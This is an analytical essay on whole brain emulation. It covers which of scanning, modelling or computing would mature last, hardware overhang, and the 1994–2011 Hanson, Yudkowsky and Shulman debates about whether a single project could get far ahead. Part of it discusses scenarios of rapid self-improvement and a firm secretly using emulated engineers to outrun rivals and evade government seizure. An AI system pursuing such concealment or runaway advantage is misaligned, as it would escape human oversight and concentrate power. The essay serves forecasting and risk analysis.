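# Which obstacle to brain emulation would fall last, and whether emulation would arrive suddenly

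## What brain emulation needs and what a sudden arrival would mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular brain as software. Researchers would record the brain's structure in fine detail and build a computer model from the record. When run, the model should behave much as the original brain would. Science fiction writers usually call this "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and nobody can yet faithfully copy even a worm's nervous system.

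Most technical work on brain emulation starts from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report written at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of Oxford University. Sandberg and Bostrom drew on a two-day workshop that the institute had held the year before with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, and they described the report as a first draft. It mostly leaves aside ethics, personal identity and economics, and concentrates on what someone would have to build and which unknowns could make the project fail.

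The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. A simulation only has to match outward results, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of description. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep this distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or fail to find it.

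Brain emulation can succeed to different degrees. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a model that produces brain-like activity such as slow-wave sleep ranks below one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, which ranks below one that keeps most of the scanned person's memories and skills. They list the ability to do a normally human job as a separate criterion. Arguments about economic upheaval assume that emulations meet this criterion, but an early one could easily fail to. According to the 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, most demonstrations so far hold connection strengths fixed. An emulation built that way could not learn, and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

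### From tissue to running model

The method that Sandberg and Bostrom consider technologically simplest destroys the brain it copies. Technicians preserve the tissue after death by chemical fixation or freezing, cut it into pieces small enough to handle, and image every piece with a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the images must resolve details of about 5 nanometres.

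Preserved tissue has no electrical activity, so anything the brain stored only in ongoing firing is lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to lose its memories of the period just before the scan, but probably not much else. People have remained themselves after comas, and after near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.

Software then lines up the images, corrects for distortion and damage, and follows each cell's branches from slice to slice. It also has to find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

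A connectome alone is not enough to run an emulation. Each cell and synapse also needs equations for how it responds to input and changes its state, and those equations need numbers, such as how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires. Sandberg and Bostrom considered estimating these numbers from images the hardest and least understood step of all. They point out that many synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor that working synapses have, yet the two kinds look the same in an electron microscope. The scanning team would have to label the receptor to tell them apart.

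Zanichelli and colleagues add an earlier step, in which researchers record the activity of a living animal's neurons and stimulate some of them to see how the others respond. The recordings help to set the model's parameters and later to test it. But the team expects recordings in mammals to cover only part of the brain for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to learn from small animals how a cell's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply that to mammal brains.

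None of these steps requires a theory of how brains produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that the brain's large-scale behaviour will follow from a sufficiently complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They accept that researchers would still need to know which details are worth recording and have some idea of what a healthy brain does, so that they could test an emulation.

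The finished model also needs a simulated or robotic body and an environment. A brain cut off from sensation and movement begins to develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. The body model turns outgoing nerve signals into movements and sends sensory signals back. Some learned control of movement is stored in the spinal cord, so an emulation with a generic cord might need months of subjective time to relearn how to move.

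### Three technologies and one arrival date

These steps fall into three groups. Scanning covers preserving, cutting and imaging the brain. Modelling, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "translation", covers turning the images into runnable software, including learning how each type of cell behaves. Computing power means enough processing speed, memory and bandwidth to run that software. The economist Robin Hanson lists essentially the same requirements in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), a talk on emulation's social consequences: fast parallel computers, scans with fine spatial and chemical resolution, and good models of every cell type.

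Having two of the three is no use. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a trivial number for a modern computer, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. What they still lack is adequate knowledge of how those neurons and synapses behave. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, accordingly takes the arrival date to be the latest of three dates:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{scanning}},\; T_{\text{modelling}},\; T_{\text{computing}})$$

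The computing date depends on the budget, because it is when some project can first afford a big enough machine. A government willing to spend a billion dollars reaches that point earlier than a laboratory with a million.

Suppose, for illustration, that computing power becomes sufficient in 2035, scanning in 2045 and modelling in 2060. Emulation would then arrive in 2060. A breakthrough that brought scanning forward by ten years would not change that date, and neither would faster progress in chips. But by 2060 chips would have had 25 years to improve beyond what an emulation needs, and faster progress would increase that surplus.

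Gaps like this are plausible because different people pay for the three technologies. Businesses, gamers and scientists would buy better computers even if nobody wanted to emulate brains. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend mainly on research money and niche applications. A few necessary pieces, such as handling very large amounts of brain tissue or inferring a cell's function from its image, have hardly any customers outside emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress on those pieces was the hardest to forecast. They concluded that if the main capabilities develop relatively independently, they are unlikely to all become good enough at the same time.

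The three technologies are only relatively independent. Better scans give modellers more to work with, and scanning teams can use better models to decide what to look for. Sandberg suggested that his 2014 calculation should perhaps include such feedback. Slow progress in one field can also reduce demand and funding for related fields. Counting only three technologies is a simplification, too. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, objects that emulation depends on a whole network of prerequisites, that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them, and that the real bottleneck may be among the rest. Tissue preservation is one candidate, since scanning is ready only when all its components are, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that existing methods would probably not meet the demands of scanning an entire brain.

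### How much detail is enough

All three dates also depend on how detailed the model has to be, which is still unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. The coarsest treat whole brain regions or averaged groups of neurons as units, and the finest is quantum physics. The levels in between matter most for emulation, and each includes everything in the next coarser level.

| Level | What the model adds |
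| --- | --- |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, when each one fires, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels (the pores that let charge through), usually in several compartments per cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of cell chemistry |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
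| 8–9. Protein complexes | The states of protein assemblies and their positions inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of individual molecules |

Emulation is feasible only if one can model the brain at some level of this ladder and ignore the levels below, a property physicists call scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer program will do without tracking the currents in the chip, because small electrical details don't affect the logic. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would fail if brains also lacked it at every practicable level.

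Most people at the 2007 workshop guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. This was an informal poll of a small group, many of them already interested in emulation, so it is weak evidence. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question as unresolved and say that hormones, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and diffusing signal molecules, among other things, might matter.

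Modelling the brain in finer detail takes much more computing power and far more data, though of a simpler kind. It also requires less understanding, because the modeller can let the behaviour of a cell or circuit emerge from its chemistry instead of having to know what the whole cell or circuit does. The finishing dates for scanning, modelling and computing are therefore less independent than their separate funding suggests. If proteins matter, scanners must record them, modellers must write rules for them, and computers must track them, so all three dates move later.

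Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that the first emulations may need a finer level of detail than later ones, because at first nobody will know what is safe to leave out. If so, the computing power needed to run an emulation could drop quickly after the first success, as developers strip out details that prove unnecessary.

### Hardware overhang

If computing power is ready well before scanning or modelling, the first emulation will arrive in a world with far more computing power than it needs. This surplus is called a hardware overhang, a term from AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which large quantities of existing hardware can switch to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. If the software comes first, the early systems are expensive and stay rare for a while. Anders Sandberg applied the idea to brain emulation in a 2010 blog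 post, *Why early singularities are softer*.

Someone with spare computing power can use it to run more copies of an emulation or to run one faster. Hanson assumes that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a very wide range, so the computers for a thousand emulations at human speed could instead run one emulation a thousand times faster. Sandberg's 2014 paper adds that speed is limited by how well a brain's work divides among processors that must keep exchanging signals. This doesn't limit the number of copies, because each can run on its own machine.

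### Four meanings of "sudden"

People who call the arrival of emulation sudden may mean any of four things. The first is short warning, where outsiders see little sign of emulation until it works. Sandberg and Bostrom's "surprise scenario", in which society has had little time to consider the prospect, is an example. The second is early abundance, with many emulations or very fast ones soon after the first, which an overhang makes possible. The third is a large lead, where one developer can do for months or years what no rival can. The fourth is rapid economic change afterwards. Hanson notes that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, and argues that it could double every month or week once factories can make substitutes for workers as easily as they make machines. But he describes a world that has settled down after the transition, so his figure is not an estimate of how abrupt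 the beginning would be.

These can occur separately. For example, several laboratories might publish emulations of mice and then monkeys over fifteen years, sharing their scans and code, while computers become very cheap. Everyone would know roughly when to expect the first human emulation. Once it worked, each laboratory could run a million copies within days. Emulations would then be abundant, but there would have been ample warning and nobody would have a lead. If governments forbade commercial use, the economy might barely change.

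A secret project that had to model proteins might one day unveil a single emulation running at a tenth of human speed on a billion-dollar machine. The world would have had no warning, and the project might be years ahead of its rivals, but one slow, costly emulation would do little to the economy. Running costs could be high even if emulation doesn't require modeling proteins. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the price of one emulation at tens of thousands of dollars an hour, far above what most human workers cost.

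The order in which the technologies mature affects all of this, and perhaps safety too. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that how risky emulation is probably depends on the path of the research leading to it. Computing power, scanning or modelling could be the last to become good enough, which gives three cases to compare: compute-last, scan-last and model-last. The question is which is most likely, and how much warning, abundance, competitive advantage and economic disruption each would bring.

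## 1994 to 2011: why a working emulation might appear all at once

Fourteen years before the 2008 roadmap, Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First*, an article in the futurist magazine *Extropy*, that emulation would arrive suddenly. He had by then spent nine years researching artificial intelligence. He thought most distant technologies were too hard to foresee in detail, but emulation seemed to him an exception because its main consequences would be clear whatever had happened beforehand.

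### Hanson's 1994 argument

Hanson starts from a guess that human-level AI is extremely hard to design. Better chips would then make computers as powerful as a brain well before anyone knew how to make them think like one. In the meantime, human labour would stay valuable. Machines might beat people at many tasks and make workers many times more productive, but output would still fall substantially if people worked less. The argument depends on labour staying valuable, because otherwise nobody would pay much for an emulated worker.

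Next, neuroscientists work out how small pieces of the brain behave. The pieces could be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, as long as each has a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours. For every kind of piece, they need a "good enough" rule for how its state changes in response to its inputs. Hanson is confident that such rules exist, because ordinary physics and chemistry act locally and brain states survive small disturbances. He acknowledges that the rules may be hard to find.

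A team then takes a brain apart, records each piece with its state and connections, and runs a model of the whole brain on a computer. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language a program was written in can translate it without knowing how it works. Similarly, the team would have to understand cells but not memory or reasoning.

Hanson expects most "proto-uploads", models that get an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. A model that gets the details right could earn a living even with crude eyes and fingers, by writing novels or doing mathematics. Investors would therefore pay to create more of them, and as soon as they did, emulations would begin to appear in large numbers. This is the essay's "sharp transition". Copies need no childhood or training, so their number could grow as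 fast as factories could build computers for them and lenders would finance it.

Hanson did not expect the rest of the economy to change suddenly. People learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and at first most colleagues would be ordinary humans, so running an emulation much faster than a human might not repay the cost of the hardware. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, so he expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

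### Where the essay assumes cheap computing

Hanson places the whole sequence "after we have human-level hardware". He gives a reason to expect such hardware before human-level AI software, but that doesn't show it will be ready before scanning and modelling. A computer that matches the brain's processing power may still not be powerful enough to emulate a brain. The essay's worked example assumes 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second, and a model that had to track proteins would need far more.

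If computing power were the last obstacle to fall, the first working emulation would cost more to run than it could earn. Investors would have little reason to copy it until computing prices dropped, and emulations would then spread over some years, starting with the best-paid jobs. Hanson's sharp transition therefore depends on computing power not coming last, as well as on a working model.

Hanson thought this order meant that if politicians held up emulation research, the eventual transition would be more sudden, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. He wanted researchers to hurry for this reason. With nanotechnology that assembles products atom by atom, he thought a delay would make the transition less sudden, because ordinary factories would keep improving and end up closer to what the new ones could do. Faster computers don't close the gap to emulation in this way,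 unless they also make it possible to build AI that does the same work.

### The 2011 exchange

In 2011 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) includes the transcript. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI that soon outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because he believed a mind's power comes mainly from its huge stock of knowledge and routines. He expected machines to acquire that stock piece by piece, with many developers sharing their improvements.

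But Hanson volunteered emulation as an exception, because it would carry over everything in somebody's head at once. Until the model is good enough, its developers have nothing useful, and when it works, it works as well as the person they scanned. Hanson compared this to receiving a signal from aliens, which is noise until someone decodes it and then becomes a stream of technological secrets.

Yudkowsky restated the point as a curve. Laboratories all over the world improve their emulation technology gradually, but the quality of the resulting emulation has a step in it. A laboratory whose scanner is only slightly better than everyone else's, perhaps thanks to one extra year of work, might be the first to get over the step. He had a name for this kind of curve, "one wrong number", because dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not reach 90% of him. (He brought it up to explain why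 chimpanzees don't do science, a use of it that Hanson doubted.)

Yudkowsky then asked whether Hanson thought such a threshold more likely than not. Hanson answered that it depended on which technology was ready last. The danger came from a hardware overhang, which he now considered "relatively unlikely". He expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. His 1994 essay had assumed the opposite, and the conversation moved on before he explained the change.

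Yudkowsky replied that the step would still occur, but without the many copies, and Hanson agreed. Their exchange separated two claims that the 1994 essay combines. Whether an emulation goes abruptly from useless to competent depends on scanning and modelling, while the number of copies that can follow depends on the price of computing. The two men had already disputed a separate question in 2008, which was how much a developer would gain from being first.

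### Taking a finished design

In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online discussion she ran of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) gave a different reason to expect a jump. She thought technology almost always improves smoothly because engineers have to invent each improvement. Emulation might be different, since its developers would be "stealing" a design that evolution had already finished. She imagined an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Humans might get better at picking locks for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then get all of it on the day they open the lock.

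The comparison explains how steady progress in scanning could accompany a sudden change in what people can do. It also assumes that everything of value is behind a single lock. One participant in the discussion objected that there is a continuum between learning principles from the brain and copying it in detail. On the way to a copy, neuroscientists might reproduce particular abilities or find ideas that AI developers could use. The participant still thought emulation unusually likely to produce a big jump, especially if imaging and computing became very good while understanding of the brain stayed poor. But if progress rarely comes in jumps, that is also some reason to doubt that it will come through emulation.

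Grace accepted the continuum and changed the analogy to many locked boxes, which people open with some mixture of lock-picking and knowledge of nanotechnology. She still expected a jump over much of the range, wherever copying accounts for a large share of the work. Her revised version is more plausible, but the size of the jump now depends on how much the first few boxes are worth.

There are few precedents to check this against. Another participant proposed the Human Genome Project, which spent most of its time improving its machines and read the largest share of the genome in its final year. That was a steep rise, though the participant didn't consider it a jump. An important difference from emulation is that biologists can use half a genome.

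### Crude versions and useful parts

Inventors usually make a bad version of a thing before a good one. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes the 2011 exchange and raises the question of why this shouldn't apply to emulation too. In one sense it does, since researchers already have crude models of worm, fly and mouse circuits. People disagree about whether crude models of human brains would be worth anything, and to whom.

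The AI industry is one possible customer. Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) argues that anyone working towards emulation would come to understand the brain's learning methods well enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody would build it before the first emulation was ready. If so, Hanson's port would not happen as he described, because people would understand those methods before they could emulate a brain.

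Byrnes also doubts that the port could work without such understanding. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a group of neurons that fire together every few minutes while a mother suckles her young, releasing a hormone that makes her milk flow. This behavior can be described in one sentence, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual cells, even though the cells were unusually easy to reach and everyone knew what the model was supposed to do. In the model that succeeded, in 2008, the cells released chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs.

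Developers who don't know what a circuit is for would have a harder time. Byrnes writes that until the circuit's behaviour comes out right, they have a bad model "and no clue how to fix it". This supports the idea of a threshold, because a team could work for years on a model that shows no sign of being close. But it counts against porting a brain without understanding it. A team that has to learn what each circuit does to find its mistakes will also have plenty to sell before it finishes the emulation.

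Hanson answers, in a passage Byrnes quotes from Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, that the brain evolved to process signals reliably. The parts that carry signals should therefore be fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell, which would make them easier to identify and copy. He cites artificial ears and eyes as evidence, and they do show that engineers can replace part of the nervous system without understanding all of it. But they are also useful despite being much cruder than the organs they replace, which counts against the view that near misses are worthless.

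Writers on AI forums took the objection further in 2026, arguing that researchers will solve some of the many separate problems in brain emulation long before others. For some time before a team can copy a whole human brain, it will be able to copy smaller things, such as a patch of cortex or a mouse's brain. An AI developer who got hold of the mouse model wouldn't need it to resemble a person, and could enlarge its cortex many times over and train it like any other neural network. Critics replied that a wiring diagram records what an animal has learned but reveals much less about how it learns, and that decades of published work on the mouse cortex are already available. Nobody has demonstrated the enlarged mouse cortex, so its usefulness remains a guess.

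Partial understanding of the brain already attracts funding. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. Far less effort goes into emulation itself. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* counts only a few hundred researchers working on it worldwide. Investment has therefore begun before the first emulated worker, contrary to what Hanson's "dawn" suggests, although most of it is going to neighbouring work.

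This objection makes it hard to believe that emulation would arrive without warning. It is weaker against the idea of a sharp threshold, because a mouse cortex inside an AI system is not an emulated person, and the number of emulated people could still go from zero to millions. It is stronger against Hanson's first premise. If AI built from parts of brains, or AI of any other kind, takes over most human work first, the first emulation will face competitors much cheaper than people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the cost of an emulation's thinking orders of magnitude above that of AI systems, and doubts that emulations could ever compete with AI for mental work. In that case, emulation could still cross a sharp threshold with hardly any effect on the economy.

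### What a damaged mind is worth

Defenders of the threshold can accept all this and reply that an employer has no use for a mind that only mostly works. Hanson's proto-uploads, which go mad, are one example. He gave another in 2011, explaining that people don't employ chimpanzees because a chimpanzee may do a task well for a couple of hours, then smash everything in the room the following week and wipe out the value of its earlier work. An emulation with a subtle emotional fault could do just as much damage, however clever it was the rest of the time.

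In the same debate, Hanson said that chimpanzees would find plenty of jobs, even in scientific laboratories, if they were willing to follow instructions. By that reasoning, an emulation with low ability would have some value if it were reliable. So would one that worked well for ten minutes, since its owner could restart it from a saved state for every task. But it would learn nothing from one task to the next, and it would be competing with AI on short jobs that AI does cheaply.

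Brain injuries suggest that there is some middle ground. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* infers that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is fairly robust but its learning rules are more delicate. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might keep working but could develop a different temperament and different habits of learning from the original person, as someone might after years on a drug. An employer might still find such an emulation acceptable, even if it might not satisfy a person hoping to survive as software.

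However, brain injuries are an imperfect guide to the effects of modelling errors. An injury removes some cells but leaves the others working properly, and the brain can adapt. A modelling error may put the same fault into every cell of one type throughout the brain, and also disable the processes that would otherwise compensate for it.

### How usefulness would have to rise with fidelity

The two sides are assuming different curves. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has *n* parts, that each is right with probability *p*, and that errors are independent. If a single bad part ruins the whole, as with a phone number, the chance of a working mind is

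$$P(\text{works}) = p^{\,n}$$

Byrnes guesses that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional components, so *n* = 1,000 is a reasonable figure to try. If each component instead contributes a small share of the value, the expected value is *p* times the value of a complete mind.

| Chance that each part is right | Chance of a working mind if every part is essential | Expected share of full value if parts simply add up |
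| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 99.99% |

The case for a sudden arrival requires something like the middle column, at least for the parts that keep a mind sane and able to learn. It also requires the gains from partial models to be small, or to go to people other than those who would employ emulations. The case against it requires the right-hand column, or a brain in which most faults reduce ability slightly and few are fatal. In his 1994 essay, Hanson uses both ideas. He argues from the brain's stability against small disturbances that a good enough model exists, but expects models that fall slightly short to fail completely. These claims are compatible only if the brain tolerates small random errors but fails when a whole mechanism is missing.

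That may be true, but nobody has measured it in a human brain model. The McGovern Institute at MIT quotes a researcher who says scientists don't even agree on what "good enough" means.

A steep curve would not guarantee a sudden arrival either. If the error rate in the middle column fell tenfold every ten years, the chance of success would take twenty years to rise from almost zero to 90%, and Yudkowsky's laboratory would gain little from being one year ahead. But if most of the remaining errors came from one molecule that nobody had thought to label, a single new stain could produce the same improvement in a team's next scan.

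## 2008: whether the first project could outrun its rivals

One project might have a working emulation before any of its rivals. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks in blog posts about how far ahead a single developer of machine intelligence could get. Most of the debate concerned AI, but on 22 November Hanson posted about emulation, the version of the question he understood best. Carl Shulman, who later presented the hardware-overhang argument with Sandberg, replied with his own post the same day. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted both posts, with the comments, in their 2013 book.

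### A lead of about a year

Hanson's post, *Emulations Go Foom*, allows for a first emulation that is very expensive to run, whereas his 1994 essay had assumed cheap hardware. ("Foom" was the debaters' word for sudden runaway growth in ability.) An emulation has little direct value if it costs more than any human wage, adjusted for its speed, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth trillions of dollars. Hanson thought no investor would put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1% chance of success, because too many clever-sounding people make wild claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, and most of them to fail within a decade.

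Eventually one of the projects would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to be able to copy the successful method without starting again. He also expected news of the success to bring them plenty of money. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper by taking shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily, but further savings to become hard to find soon afterwards. The project would start selling once running costs fell well below the wages of some profession. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and employers would need time to reorganise around it. Meanwhile, another project might find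 the cheaper design. The winner could make many trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not think it could take over.

### A project that staffs itself

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman's reply, concentrates on the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a hired one. From then on, the project gains more by copying its own engineers than by recruiting outsiders or working with competitors. A copy already knows the design, and it can study an unfamiliar field at high speed, after which the project can duplicate it. Computing hardware, rather than the supply of experts, then limits the research.

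Shulman argued that if a few thousand people of mixed ability had been making good progress up to that point, millions of copies of the best of them should achieve far more, even with diminishing returns. A government could provide the hardware by handing over many of its country's server farms. He thought a private firm would have to hide what it had, or the government would seize it. The firm could pay for computing by selling music, games and books online without revealing who made them, or by secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

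Shulman wrote that because an emulation would cost less than a high salary, a government could run "many millions" of copies immediately. That doesn't follow, because the running cost determines when copying becomes profitable, while the number of copies depends on how much hardware exists. If an emulated engineer uses $100,000 of computing a year, a million of them use $100 billion a year, on machines that somebody must already have built. A government could run millions immediately only if there were already a large hardware overhang.

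### The growth model

Shulman described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that anyone has spent on improving the emulation's design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing available to the project. Efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

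because *h* times *e* is the number of researchers at work. As they learn, they find ways to run an emulation on less hardware, so the same machines hold more researchers. Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run and did not say how *e* depends on *s*. The simplest choice to work through is a power law, *e* = *ks<sup>a</sup>*, in which each doubling of knowledge multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. The exponent *a* measures the returns to research.

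Economists use the same equation for the growth of knowledge in general, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews its three cases. Starting from a stock *s*<sub>0</sub>, the solutions are

$$s(t)=\left[s_0^{\,1-a}+(1-a)hkt\right]^{\frac{1}{1-a}} \quad (a \neq 1), \qquad s(t)=s_0\,e^{hkt} \quad (a=1)$$

In the second formula, *e* is the mathematical constant. When *a* is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *a* equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Sandberg takes such a date as a warning of an abrupt change, and thinks factors missing from the equation would take over before that date.

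Suppose a project took 5,000 researchers ten years, or 50,000 researcher-years, and its hardware can initially run 50,000 emulated researchers.

| Returns to research | First doubling of knowledge | Tenth doubling | First doubling with ten times the hardware | Tenth doubling with ten times the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* = 0.5 | 10 months | 19 years | 30 days | 1.9 years |
| *a* = 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 25 days | 25 days |
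| *a* = 1.5 | 7 months | 9 days | 21 days | 23 hours |

The first doubling takes about the same time in all three rows, so neither the project nor its rivals could easily tell at first which case they were in. By the tenth doubling, the three cases differ greatly.

Ten times the hardware makes every stage pass ten times faster. This holds for any relation between knowledge and efficiency, because the time needed to get from one level of knowledge to another is

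$$t = \frac{1}{h}\int_{s_1}^{s_2}\frac{ds}{e(s)}$$

and *h* appears only as a divisor in front. A process that was slowing down still slows down. Whether improvement accelerates therefore depends on the returns to research, and the overhang determines how fast all of it happens.

### How this differs from Shulman's account

Shulman himself gave hardware a bigger role. He wrote that steady doubling requires a very specific relation between *e* and *s*, and a different one for each value of *h*. With much less hardware, self-improvement would "slow to a crawl", and with ten times more there would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

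Steady doubling needs only that *e* be proportional to *s*, whatever the hardware. The relation must differ for each *h* only if the doubling time is fixed in advance, for example at a year. On that reading, Shulman's explosion is the same kind of growth, though extremely fast, with a doubling every five weeks instead of every year.

In his summary, he makes the stronger claim that diminishing returns may use up each improvement when the hardware base is small, while a large base produces an explosion. The equation doesn't support this, because a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the emulated workforce whatever its size.

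Something close to the stronger claim is true if the model keeps the human researchers. Suppose 5,000 people are working alongside the emulations. If the hardware can run only 50 emulations, doubling their efficiency adds about 1% to the total research effort, too little for the feedback to be noticeable. If it can run five million, the same improvement nearly doubles the effort. An overhang can therefore determine whether the feedback matters at once or only after years of falling computing prices. After that, the outcome again depends on *a*.

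### Whether research would pay for itself

Hanson forecast that easy savings would come first and hard ones later, which implies that *a* starts high and then falls towards zero. If efficiency rose a thousandfold and then stopped rising, the project would have a thousand times as many researchers on the same machines, but it would not accelerate further.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find such large savings without understanding how the emulated brain worked. He argued that anyone who understood it that well could also make the emulations smarter, a possibility Hanson's scenario leaves out. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include a lot of unnecessary detail, a point also made in the 2008 roadmap. This makes the early savings more believable, but developers can remove that detail only once, so the early savings are a poor guide to later ones.

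Economists now use a more general version of the model for AI that does AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), software quality *A* grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where *E* is research labour, *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the gains are in efficiency and the hardware is fixed, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and growth accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*. The power-law version of Shulman's model is the special case where *λ* is 1 and *β* is 1/*a*.

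Acceleration can be gradual even when the condition holds. In the paper's worked example, *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.39, and efficiency has to rise roughly 360-fold, or about 8.5 doublings, before the growth rate increases tenfold. If savings on emulations ended at a thousandfold, growth with those returns would end up about 15 times faster than at the start, which is a large increase but far from an instantaneous jump.

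Shulman's equation also assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much knowledge. Sandberg doubted this in *Why early singularities are softer*, writing that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. If researchers duplicate each other's work, ten times the hardware speeds up research by a factor of only 10<sup>*λ*</sup>, or about three when *λ* is 0.5. A project could avoid some of this loss by running its emulations faster instead of making more of them.

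It is also doubtful how much copying would help the first project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, but notes that counting heads awkwardly implies that enough first-year computer science students would outperform a leading AI researcher. An emulation project would do better than the students because it could copy its best engineers. But a million copies of one engineer are likely to have many of the same ideas, at least until they have worked on different problems.

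Researchers need machines for experiments as well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the answer depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. If labour is a poor substitute, a software-only explosion requires returns so strong that even a constant number of human researchers would set one off. Emulation projects may suffer less from this bottleneck than AI laboratories do. Most of their experiments would consist of running a modified emulation to see whether it stayed sane, and every gain in efficiency would also reduce the computing power those tests need.

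The tests would still take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. It also notes that speeding up research tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human progress into each year, which could be dangerous by itself. Similarly, even with *a* below 1, an overhang might give one project several years' worth of improvements before its competitors had finished copying the original.

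### Opportunity cost and outside money

Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. Profits from emulations would make a project rich, he said, but being rich doesn't make anyone better at finding new ways to get richer, and everybody else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky replied that whoever has the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. If an emulation works on the project's own design, the project can't rent it out, so its true cost is the lost rent. Hanson argued that if firms gained much from supplying themselves at wholesale prices, they would merge into large cooperatives, but in practice conglomerates are often more efficient when broken up.

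The strength of this reply depends on how scarce hardware is. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and could be rented out for $200,000. If the project has machines for only a hundred engineers, it gives up $200,000 a year in rent for each one it keeps for its own work. If it can easily buy more machines, it can rent out a hundred engineers and run another thousand for itself at $20,000 each. A large hardware overhang therefore removes most of the opportunity cost.

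Hanson's own prediction of slow adoption weakens the reply further. If regulators and customers need months or years to accept emulations, the project can't earn much by renting them out during that time, so it has little better to do with them than research.

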